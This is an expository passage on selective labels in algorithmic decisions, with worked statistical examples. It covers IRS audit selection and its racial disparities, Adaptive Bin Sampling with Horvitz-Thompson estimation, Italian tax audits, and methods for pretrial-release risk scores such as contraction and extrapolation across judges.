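Another possible explanation is that Black claimants underreport more tax. Operational audits alone can't settle this, so Elzayn and colleagues combined them with the random audits. For people of race j who underreport an amount k, Bayes' rule gives

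P(S = 1 | j, k) = P(k | S = 1, j) × P(S = 1 | j) / P(k | j)

The numerator comes from the operational audits and the estimated audit rates by race. The denominator, the share of the whole group that underreports k, comes from the random audits. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, 10% of those audits find that the taxpayer owes about $5,000, and random audits show that 6% of the group owes about that much. The audit rate among people who owe about $5,000 is then 10% × 3% / 6% = 5%.

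Black claimants tended to underreport more. But at every level of underreporting, from people who owed nothing extra to the tenth who owed the most, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others. Differences in underreporting therefore can't explain the whole gap in audit rates.

### Predicting overclaimed credits or all underreported tax

The researchers then simulated other ways for the IRS to choose which claimants to audit. They treated the randomly audited claimants as the population, ranked them by various rules, and selected from the top until they reached 1.45%, the real audit rate for EITC returns. They could do this only because the random audits give a result for every return in the sample, including those a rule would not select.

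Two rules ranked returns by the amount of refundable credits overclaimed, and two by total underreported tax. For each target, one rule used the true amounts, which the IRS could never know in advance, and the other used predictions from a random forest trained on random audits. The audit rates by race below come from the probabilistic estimator.

| Ranking rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audit | Returns with an ineligible dependent | Returns with underreported business income |
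|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True credit overclaim | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 80% | 27% |
| Predicted credit overclaim | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33% | 31% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27% | 86% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 4% | 84% |

Rules that target credits select Black claimants more often than other claimants, while rules that target total underreporting select them less often. The real audit rates, 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, are close to the rates under the predicted-credit rule.

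The reversal happens because the two targets rank different mistakes highest. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims a child and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of their business income and so appears poor enough for the EITC. This second claimant receives $2,000 too much in credits and underpays $20,000 in total. The first claimant ranks higher under a rule based on overclaimed credits, but lower under one based on total underpaid tax. An overclaimed credit has a legal maximum, but hidden income has no such limit.

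Auditors rejected at least one dependent on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Very large amounts of hidden business income were rare in both groups, but about four times as common among non-Black claimants. The researchers didn't investigate why the rates of errors about children differ, but they suggest lower marriage rates among Black Americans as a possible reason. Someone who lives with a partner they aren't married to and helps support the partner's child generally can't claim that child.

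If the aim is to find unpaid tax, the overclaimed credit is a proxy label, much as a patient's medical bills can be a proxy for illness. It correctly measures one kind of error and is misleading only when the agency treats it as a measure of all errors.

The choice of target accounts for only part of the gap, because prediction errors make it larger. Ranking by true overclaims produces a gap of 1.08 points, while ranking by predicted overclaims produces a gap of 1.75 points. Missing records may contribute. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who can claim a child, and certificates for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack the father's details.

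The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so it is less certain how well these simulations describe the real system. The evidence that they describe it well is circumstantial but fairly strong. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and the simulated rule with that aim comes close to reproducing the real audit rates for both groups.

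### Why the IRS concentrates on credits

The IRS has reasons for this focus. An estimated 25% or so of EITC payments are improper, and the government lists the EITC and two other refundable credits as high-priority programmes at risk of significant improper payments. The high audit rate dates back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. About two-thirds of EITC audits also happen before the IRS pays the refund, so it can withhold the money instead of trying to recover it. But Congress does not require the agency to prioritise overclaimed credits over other errors.

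Credit audits are also cheap. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Moving from a credit target to a total-tax target would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, which would increase the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345.

Elzayn and colleagues point out that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. The predicted-total rule finds about $4,200 more per audit than the predicted-credit rule, for roughly $310 more in examiners' time. This argument holds only if the IRS can pay for the extra time. With a fixed budget, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits under the predicted-total rule. Since each audit would find less than twice as much on average, the IRS would probably find less tax overall. The researchers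 accept that changing the target might force the IRS to audit fewer EITC returns, at least in the short term.

### Whether someone owes tax, or how much

Black and colleagues had already found that the choice of prediction target matters across the whole income range. They trained models on random audits from 2010 to 2014, setting aside a quarter of the data for testing. Some models predicted whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, and others the amount. They then used each model to select the same number of audits, about 1.1 million a year.

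| Model | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found no substantial error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest predicting whether tax is owed | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest predicting how much is owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicted whether tax was owed did so very well, but it found only half as much money as the simple classifier and selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Such a model treats a $300 error the same as a $300,000 one, so it favours returns where an error of any size is almost certain. Errors by people with high incomes are larger and more common, but harder to predict. Predicting the amount owed instead moved audits towards these people, but more audits found nothing.

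Standard methods for making classifiers fairer did much worse than changing the prediction target. Requiring the random forest to detect the same share of underpayers at each income level reduced the tax it found to $0.7 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners.

Audit costs also complicate this result. An audit in the top tenth of incomes costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, ranking returns by predicted amount alone yielded $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from ranking by the chance of an error. Ranking by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost yielded about $21 billion, but it selected almost only low-income taxpayers. So even when a model is trained on random audits and predicts a sensible target, a small budget can shift audits back towards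 the poor. Part of the cost difference is a policy choice, since the IRS audits poorer people mostly by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission.

### New models and fewer audits

The IRS responded to some of these findings. Elzayn and colleagues report that it announced plans to study whether it could check more business income and deductions by mail, which would make such audits cheaper. In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, published a report on equity in the selection of refundable-credit returns. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out only two of the 16 recommendations made across that report and two related reports, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026).

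The IRS has been building models that are not trained on audit results. TIGTA reviewed three such projects in May 2025, covering individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships. The credit-audit programme was not among them. One model for individuals is trained on nearly all of a year's returns to predict the amount on each line. It then scores each line by how far the reported amount is from the prediction, and passes the three most suspicious issues to an examiner, who can ignore them or add others.

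This avoids selective labels, because every return lists amounts, whether or not it is audited. But the model measures how unusual a line is, which is only a proxy for whether it is wrong. If most people in a trade hide a similar share of their cash income, none of them will stand out, but an honest family with very large medical bills might. A pilot of a related model, which would choose whole returns to audit, gave some sign of this trade-off. The results suggested it would bring in more tax per hour of examiners' work but also lead to more audits that changed nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it.

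TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for measuring whether its deployed models did better than the methods they replaced. The agency had tested them beforehand, using random samples and control groups for the individual models and past audit results for others, but it did not follow up after deployment. The inspector general recommended that the IRS measure the models' performance regularly and use audit results to refine them, for instance by dropping issues that repeatedly prove unproductive. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

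Feeding audit results back in this way would reintroduce some of the selection problem, because they can reveal false alarms but provide little information about missed cases. For large partnerships, the IRS had started to review a sample of returns that its model rated as free of risk. This is a better way to find missed cases and doesn't require random audits of the whole population.

Any such check needs auditors, and the IRS has lost many of them. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. New audits of individuals fell by 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue dropped from $10 billion to $6.5 billion over the same period.

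The research unit that supports much of the agency's AI work also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits could eventually leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones, for example after a change in tax law alters how people behave. GAO did not measure a shortage. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that Treasury officials point to a 12% rise in enforcement revenue early in fiscal 2026. But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, which produces no new audit results to train models on.

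The damage to the data depends on which audits the IRS cuts. A 30% fall in operational audits would not by itself weaken a risk score trained on random ones. The random audits are few enough for the IRS to keep while the total shrinks, but they are hard to justify when examiners are scarce, because each takes a lot of work and may concern a return with nothing visibly wrong. They would be easier to justify if the IRS adopted selection rules that let the same audits both raise revenue and measure the population.

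## Choosing tax audits that both raise revenue and measure the population

A tax agency that audits only the returns its model scores highest collects the most money it can this year, but learns little about everyone else. It can't use the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, because the audited returns are the ones it expected to be worst. The agency also trains next year's model on these audits, so that model will have few examples of the kinds of return that this year's model wrongly rated as safe.

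The IRS deals with this by running random and operational audits separately. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the population. Three of the eight authors worked at the IRS and the rest at universities. They wanted a method whose estimate of the average underpayment is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions. Government-wide guidance from 2018 asked for unbiased estimates of improper payments. Later guidance is looser, but the IRS still makes unbiased estimates a priority.

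### Replaying nine years of random audits

Henderson and colleagues simulated different rules for selecting audits, using the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had audited every return in this data, so the researchers knew what the audits selected by any rule would have found. In each simulated year, a rule could select 600 of about 11,000 returns. Audit results arrived a year late, as they often do in reality, so every rule started with two years of random selection. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the returns.

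The simplest rule is greedy selection. A random forest trained on all the audits so far predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find, and the agency audits the 600 returns with the highest predictions. The agency estimates the average underpayment by averaging the model's predictions for all returns, audited or not.

A second rule selects a small share of the audits, such as 10%, at random and the rest greedily. The agency can again use the model's predictions for its estimate, or it can ignore the model and use only the 60 or so random audits.

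Optimism-based selection scores each return by the average prediction of the forest's trees plus a multiple of the variance among those predictions. The variance term is a bonus for uncertainty. It raises a return's score when the trees' predictions differ, and an audit then shows which predictions were right.

Greedy and optimistic selection give most returns no chance of an audit, so positivity fails and weighting can't correct the results. Adding some randomness to the scores is not enough to fix this. The longer version of *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports a test on census data in which each score was drawn at random from a range around its prediction and every round of selection was simulated 1,000 times. About 75% of the estimated selection probabilities were zero.

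### Adaptive Bin Sampling

The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives every return a known chance of selection. With a budget of K audits, it works like this:

1. Predict the underpayment on every return and audit the ζ returns with the highest predictions.
2. Convert the remaining predictions into risk scores with a rising function. A setting called α controls its steepness. When α is near zero, all returns score about the same, and when it is large, the riskiest returns score far above the others.
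3. Sort these returns into strata, or bins, with similar scores. Each bin must hold at least K − ζ returns.
4. Give each bin h a probability π_h in proportion to its average score.
5. For each of the remaining K − ζ audits, draw a bin using these probabilities, then draw a return from that bin by lot.

If bin h holds N_h returns, each of them has the following chance of an audit:

p = (K − ζ) × π_h / N_h

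The agency then applies the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two survey statisticians published in 1952. It divides each amount found, r, by the chance that the agency would audit that return. For a population of N returns,

Estimated average = (1/N) × [sum of r over the top ζ returns + sum of r/p over the returns drawn by lot]

This is a form of importance weighting. The agency set the selection probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them from old records.

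Suppose an agency has 1,000 returns and can audit 125. It audits the 100 highest-scoring returns outright, then puts the next 100 in a middle bin and the other 800 in a low bin. The middle bin's average score is four times the low bin's, so each of the 25 remaining audits is drawn from the middle bin with probability 0.8 and from the low bin with probability 0.2. About 20 will come from the middle bin and 5 from the low one.

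| Group | Returns | True average underpayment | Audits | Chance of an audit | Weight (1/p) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top returns | 100 | $10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Middle bin | 100 | $4,000 | 20 | 20% | 5 | $400,000 |
| Low bin | 800 | $500 | 5 | 0.625% | 160 | $400,000 |

If the average result of the audits in each bin happens to equal that bin's true average, the weighted totals add up to $1.8 million, or $1,800 per return, which is correct. The unweighted average of the 125 audits would be $8,660.

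The estimate is right on average but well off in any one year, because the five audits in the low bin rarely match that bin's average exactly. Suppose 40 of the bin's 800 returns hide $10,000 each and the rest are clean. About 78% of the time, the audits miss all 40 and the estimate is $1,400. About 20% of the time, they find one, which counts as 160, and the estimate jumps to $3,000.

To limit this, the method has an optional minimum probability for each bin, called the trim. Raising the low bin's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would halve its weights to 80, but it would also move five audits away from the middle bin, where audits raise more revenue.

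### Revenue, bias and spread

The table shows results for the best settings of each rule. Revenue is the total over the nine years. Bias is the average gap between the estimated and true average underpayment, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimate over the 20 runs. Both are percentages of the true average. A "no change" audit finds less than $200.

| Selection rule | Source of the estimate | Revenue | Bias | Spread | No change |
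|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | Model | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy with 10% random | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with 10% random | Random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | Weighted audits | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for precision | Weighted audits | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
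| All random | All audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All the rules except fully random selection found similar amounts, with overlapping confidence intervals. They differ much more in how accurately they measure the population. The IRS estimated the gross tax gap at $441 billion at the time, and a 16.4% error in that figure would be about $72 billion. The random audits in the fourth row are unbiased in theory, and their 4.3% bias is probably due to their small number.

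Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminates the bias, but its estimates vary widely. In a single year, the biased estimate in the third row is usually closer to the truth. That estimate's typical error, counting both bias and spread, is 10.5%, compared with 26.8% for Adaptive Bin Sampling when set for precision. One reason is that the model reuses audits from earlier years, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimate uses only the current year's.

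The case for the unbiased method is stronger at full scale. Both settings in the table use 80% of the audits on the top returns, so the weighted estimate depends on only 120 audits drawn at random. The real random programme has about 15,000 audits a year, 25 times the replay's total budget. If spread shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, a programme of that size would cut the spread from 24.5% to about 5%. This estimate is rough because the real population is far more varied than the replay's 11,000 returns. More audits would not reliably shrink the greedy rule's bias, because they would still go to the returns the model already ranks highest.

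A fairer comparison is with a rule that also chooses 120 audits at random but gives every return the same chance of selection. Its audits found $38.7 million, with a spread of 29.9%. Adaptive Bin Sampling set for precision found more money, with a smaller spread.

Adaptive Bin Sampling also reduces the burden on people who have paid what they owe. In the example above, 125 fully random audits would include about 100 people from the low bin, while Adaptive Bin Sampling would include five. In the replay, 38% of its audits still led to no change, compared with more than half of the fully random audits. Errors in the predictions contributed more to that 38% than random selection did, since the purely greedy rule did only slightly better.

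The replay makes these methods look better than they would in practice. The IRS's random sample includes extra high-income and business returns, so the average underpayment in the 2014 sample was $5,024, compared with $1,218 for all taxpayers. Greedy selection therefore included a wide variety of returns even though it isn't designed to seek variety. The researchers also assumed that every audit costs the same, but the costs of IRS audits vary.

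They also found that training on both random and greedy audits brought in between $1.3 million and $6.2 million more than training on random audits alone. This suggests that the IRS should add operational audits to the training data for its risk score, but the gain may not carry over, because every audit in the replay was thorough and real operational audits have less reliable labels.

### Combining predictions with weighted audits

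*Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Horvitz-Thompson estimate has no sampling error if each return's chance of an audit is proportional to the amount owed on it. Some preference for risky returns therefore helps with both revenue and measurement. The two aims conflict when the agency favors risky returns more strongly than this, or when its predictions are poor.

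Their selection rule makes the chance of an audit proportional to exp(prediction/β), where a larger β spreads the audits more evenly. They also use a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the model's predictions φ(x) and uses the audits to correct them:

Estimated total = sum of φ(x) over all returns + sum of (r − φ(x))/p over audited returns

Suppose that in the earlier example only 17 of the 25 draws fall in the middle bin, where every return owes $4,000. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 17 × $4,000 × 5 = $340,000, which is $60,000 too low. If the model correctly predicts $4,000 for each return, the doubly robust estimate is exactly $400,000, because there are no prediction errors to correct. In the low bin, a model that predicts $500 for everyone doesn't distinguish the 40 evaders from the rest. With five audits there, the doubly robust estimate equals the Horvitz-Thompson one and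 varies just as much. On four datasets, the new methods gave a better trade-off between revenue and spread than Adaptive Bin Sampling, with almost no bias.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of correction outside tax. A company wants to know which of several customer-service systems works best. A language model can score each conversation for about a cent, but its errors may favour one system over another. A human review costs about 20 cents, so the company wants to use reviews on conversations where the score looks doubtful.

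Suppose the language model scores 1,000 conversations from 0 to 1. Its scores are too high by 0.30 on 200 doubtful conversations and by 0.02 on the other 800, which are clear, so its average error is 0.076. Reviewers check 100 of the doubtful conversations (half) and 40 of the clear ones (5%). The average error among these 140 is 0.22, almost three times the true figure, and reviewing more conversations in the same proportions would not correct it. Weighting the reviewed doubtful conversations by 2 and the reviewed clear ones by 20 gives the correct average, (100 × 0.30 × 2 + 40 × 0.02 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.076.

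Ao and colleagues set the review probabilities higher where the language model is less reliable. In simulations, this cut total costs by about half compared with reviewing every kind of conversation at the same rate. In a test on support tickets, their method identified the best model in all 40 trials with 90% less spending on human review. Their problem is easier than the IRS's because reviews bring in no money, so they can place every review where it is most informative.

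### Italy: learning without random audits

Many tax agencies have no random audits. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2024), in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, studied about 19 million returns filed by Italian sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012. The Italian Revenue Agency audits about 2% of such returns, and local offices choose which ones. The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the audited returns for 2007 to 2009 and tested it on the other 20%. It explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion, but it ranked groups of returns well. Dropping the 10% of audits with the lowest predicted evasion would have lost only 3.1% of the evasion detected.

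The researchers used the agency's five-year deadline to estimate what better-chosen audits would have brought in. They called audits in the first three years after filing early and those in the fourth and fifth years late. A return doesn't change after filing, so a late audit shows roughly what an early one would have found. They removed the weakest 10% of early audits in each office and replaced them with the late audits that had the highest predictions.

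Replacing a tenth of the audits raised detected evasion by 39%. The widely quoted figure of 38% comes from Battaglini and colleagues' 2023 working paper. The average replacement therefore found about four times as much evasion as the average early audit. Replacing the weakest audits with average ones would have raised detected evasion by 6.5%.

Detected evasion is only a proxy for the money the agency receives. About half of the audited taxpayers appealed, didn't respond or paid only part of the bill on time, and the researchers counted recovery in all of these cases as zero. Choosing audits with a model trained to predict recovered tax increased recovered tax by 29%, or €28 million a year, while using the model trained to predict detected evasion increased detected evasion by €175 million a year.

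### Which assumption carries the Italian result

Battaglini and colleagues compared early and late audits with the same predicted evasion to look for signs that auditors had used tips or local knowledge missing from the database. The amounts of evasion found did not differ systematically, so they concluded that auditors' use of unrecorded information had not changed between the two periods. Officials also told them that the selection criteria don't depend on a return's age.

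This is reasonable evidence about early and late audits, but it can't show whether audited returns resemble unaudited ones. Suppose 1,000 returns look identical in the database. Auditors have tips about 20 of them, which hide €20,000 each, while the other 980 hide €2,000 each. If auditors check ten of the 20 early and ten late, both groups will average €20,000 and pass the test. The model will then predict €20,000 for each of the other 980 returns, ten times the true amount.

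The 39% gain was calculated from real audit results, so this error doesn't affect it as a description of the past, but it matters if an agency wants to repeat the gain. In the exercise, the model chose from returns that human auditors would later select, which nobody could have identified in advance. A model in live use would have to choose from all unaudited returns, most of which the agency will never audit. The forecast therefore holds only if these returns contain about as much underreporting as audited ones with the same predictions, which requires audit selection to depend only on recorded information.

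The researchers argue that their estimate is conservative, because auditors had passed over the replacements for three years and presumably thought them less promising. But auditors eventually chose them, perhaps for reasons the database doesn't contain. The agency also collected the evaded tax in the end, so auditing these returns sooner would raise total revenue only if the agency could fill the later audit slots with equally good returns.

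The assumption is more plausible because the researchers had the same database that the agency uses to select audits. They also excluded the 3% of audits started by the financial police or customs, who might have had other information.

They also let the model choose from never-audited returns, valuing each one at its predicted evasion. The gain rose to 83%, a figure they call speculative. The working paper attributes the increase to the size of the pool. When the researchers randomly drew only as many never-audited returns as there were late audits, the gain fell below the gain from late audits. A pool of millions contains many more returns with extreme predictions, but it also gives the model more chances to pick returns whose evasion it has overestimated, and there are no audit results to reveal those errors.

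Bias can be measured in the American replay because the true result is known for every return. The Italian study covers a far larger set of real decisions and requires no extra audits, but its main assumption is untested. To test it, the agency could audit a few hundred never-audited returns, chosen randomly from those with the highest predictions instead of from the whole population, and compare the results with the predictions. If the model is right, these audits would also pay for themselves. Lenders can run a similar test by approving some loans at random.

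### Returns with few audit results

Random audits are becoming scarcer in the United States, and some kinds of return have very few. Vossler, Goldin and Ho, in *Using Anomaly Scores from Unlabeled Data to Improve Supervised Risk Estimation*, tried to get more out of each one by also learning from returns nobody had audited. They studied expenses claimed by sole proprietors, in three steps:

1. For each line of the form, train a model on 1.34 million unaudited returns to predict the amount from the other lines.
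2. On each audited return, subtract the predicted amount from the reported one. The difference is the line's anomaly score.
3. Train a second model on the audited returns to predict the auditor's correction from both the reported amounts and the anomaly scores.

A large travel claim is normal for some businesses, so the score measures whether the claim fits the rest of the return. The third step then uses audit results to identify which unusual entries tend to be errors, unlike the IRS models that flag unusual lines without using audit results.

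The researchers trained the second model on only 1,418 random audits at a time, to simulate a type of return with few labels, and tested it on other random audits. With 1.5% of returns audited, adding the anomaly scores raised the average correction per audit by 8% over a model trained on the same audits without them. The gain was statistically significant for 12 of the 16 expense lines. It was 29% for wages but under 1% for car and truck expenses, one of the most commonly misreported items. It averaged 3.5% across the riskiest categories.

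For home-office expenses, the advantage was greatest with the fewest audits and shrank as the researchers added more. Anomaly scores therefore seem most useful for rarely audited returns, such as partnership returns, of which the IRS audited only 0.05% for 2019. The scores do not remove selection bias, however. Vossler and colleagues used random audits, but a second model trained on operational audits would still learn which oddities led to corrections among the returns that auditors had already chosen.

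## Pretrial release: outcomes known only for defendants whom judges let go

A court can hardly release defendants at random, the way a tax agency can audit returns. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial or must wait in jail, often by setting bail that the defendant may be unable to pay. Judges are supposed to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest. Many courts give judges a risk score based on the charge and the defendant's criminal history.

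A defendant in jail can't skip a hearing or commit an offence in the community, so the file shows no misconduct, whatever the defendant would have done if released. A developer who recorded these defendants as "no misconduct" would repeat the mistake of the clerk with the hygiene records, and the model would learn that the people judges worry about most are the safest. Developers usually train on released defendants only, which produces selective labels, as when a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approves.

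### What the judge sees and the file leaves out

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. At the hearing, 200 of them give the judge some reason to doubt that they will return to court. If released, 60% of these 200 would commit misconduct, compared with 20% of the other 800. Judges release 40 of the 200 and 760 of the 800.

| Group | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if released | Rate |
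|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 176 | 22% |
| Detained | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

The court has recorded outcomes only for the defendants in the top row. As with the shops that inspectors visited on tips, importance weighting leaves the recorded rate unchanged, here at 22%. More data from the same court wouldn't help either. If the court trusted the model and released everyone, there would be 280 cases of misconduct instead of the expected 220.

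*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that courts could take on unexpectedly high levels of flight risk in this way. But the researchers also used more than 150,000 bail decisions from a large city to create synthetic datasets in which they knew every outcome. They then hid some of the outcomes and found that they could still construct near-optimal decision rules. One possible reason is that a rule depends more on ranking defendants correctly than on estimating their probabilities correctly. If detained defendants are riskier than they look by about the same amount at every level of recorded risk, the ranking stays the same.

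### Contraction: making a lenient judge stricter

When a model and a judge disagree about a defendant, the outcome is missing only if the judge detained someone the model would have released. If the judge released the defendant, the file shows what that person did.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called contraction that relies on this difference. It requires a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and judges who differ in how many people they release. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 225 commit misconduct, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 190 do.

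1. Train a risk model on cases that other judges decided.
2. Use it to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants.
3. Remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk, as though the court had detained them. This leaves 800, the number the strict judge released.
4. Count the misconduct among those 800. If 55 of the 100 removed defendants committed misconduct, 225 − 55 = 170 cases remain.
5. Compare this with the strict judge's 190.

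The model's extra detentions prevent 55 cases, while the strict judge has 35 fewer than the lenient one. At the same release rate, the model therefore leads to 20 fewer cases than the strict judge, a drop of about 11%. Random assignment makes the two judges' caseloads comparable. Every outcome in the calculation is on file, so information that only the judges saw doesn't affect the result.

The comparison needs large caseloads, because with 1,000 defendants per judge a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. It also can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's. It tests a combination of judge and model, since the 100 people the lenient judge detained stay in jail whatever the model would have recommended. If the model would have released many of them, the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on its own. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*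 (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic, and notes that it evaluates a model but does nothing to improve how the model learns from selective labels.

### What New York could gain from a better ranking

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released then missed a court date. This finding requires no assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved. Using contraction, they also found that stricter judges drew their additional detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than simply detaining the next-riskiest defendants.

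The best-known estimates come from a policy simulation in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and the court releases those with the lowest risk. This policy would reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the jail population by up to 41.9% with the same number of failures to appear.

This simulation does release people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes. They first gave each detained defendant the risk of released defendants with similar records, which assumes that judges chose whom to release using only recorded information. To test this assumption, they took the people released beyond the number judges had released and multiplied their risk by larger and larger factors, until all of them would fail to appear.

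Some of the gain remains even then. Suppose judges release 740 of 1,000 defendants and 112 fail to appear. If the model's choice of 740 produces only 84 failures, the court can release 28 more people without exceeding 112, even if all 28 fail. But the 84 failures depend partly on outcomes that the researchers filled in from similar records, because the model's 740 include some people whom judges had detained. The worst-case assumption applies only to the 28 additional releases, not to those detained defendants. Contraction avoids this problem but answers a narrower question.

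### Estimating the risk of detained defendants

A court could measure the average risk of its defendants from the cases of a judge who released everyone. No judge in New York does so, but some release 85% or more of their defendants. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the differences between judges to estimate what the average risk would be if everyone were released.

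Suppose misconduct among released defendants is 30% for judges who release 70% of people, 33% for those who release 80%, and 36% for those who release 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 39% at a release rate of 100%. Since courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, this estimates the average risk of all defendants. It also implies a rate for the people each judge detained. A judge who releases 70 of 100 defendants sees 21 cases of misconduct. If releasing all 100 would have led to 39 cases, the 30 detained defendants would have accounted for the other 18, a rate of 60%.

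The real data cover 595,186 New York cases between 2008 and 2013, decided by 268 judges. Among defendants who came before the same court at the same time, assignment to judges was close to random. The researchers mainly used a local regression rather than one straight line, giving more weight to judges with release rates near 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Among released defendants, the rates were about 27% and 33%. Combined with each group's detention rate, these estimates imply that about 60% of detained white defendants and 68% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct.

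Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later fitted a conventional model to released defendants in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025). The model uses 12 inputs, such as past convictions and the type of charge. The misconduct rate among released defendants is 30%. For all defendants, the model predicts an average of about 33%, while the extrapolation across judges gives about 39%. So the recorded inputs account for roughly three of the nine percentage points by which all defendants are riskier than released ones. A more flexible model might account for more, but its adjustment would have to be three times as large to close the gap.

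### Measuring and removing discrimination in the score

A higher average score for Black defendants doesn't by itself show discrimination, because average misconduct may differ too. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare people who would behave the same way if released. Let G equal 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, and let Y* equal 1 for anyone who would commit misconduct if released. Their measure is Δ in the regression

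score = α + Δ × G + φ × Y* + error

In a linear model, each input X_k adds its own part to this gap:

Δ = sum of Γ_k × β_k

Here β_k is the weight the model gives to input k, and Γ_k is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same Y*. Suppose the share of defendants with a past felony conviction is 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants who would behave identically, perhaps because of biased policing or prosecution. If the model adds 8 points of risk for a conviction, this input adds 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points to the gap.

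To remove the gap, the researchers subtract Γ_k from the input of every Black defendant. In the example, a Black defendant with a conviction has an input of 0.9 instead of 1, and one without has −0.1 instead of 0. Among people with the same Y*, the adjusted inputs no longer differ by race on average, so no linear model that uses only these inputs can produce a gap.

The regressions don't require Y* for each detained defendant, because they depend only on a few averages, such as average misconduct, average misconduct by race, and how often misconduct occurs together with each input. The researchers calculate these averages among the defendants each judge released and extrapolate each one to a release rate of 100%, as they did for average risk.

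The conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Nearly all of the inputs contributed to this gap. If the court used the scores to detain as many people as it does now, it would release about 5% fewer Black defendants than white defendants with the same potential. The adjusted model had no such gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

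The two gains, which Arnold and colleagues together call a rare "free lunch", have different sources. Correcting for the missing outcomes, without adjusting for race, lowered the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The corrected error and the corrected model are both based on the same extrapolated averages, so if the extrapolation is wrong, the measured improvement is wrong too.

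In New York, selective labels seem to have distorted estimates of the level of risk much more than estimates of the racial gap. In the 2021 paper, a more complex model recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. An estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower. In the later paper, versions of the adjustment that used only released defendants also left small and statistically insignificant gaps.

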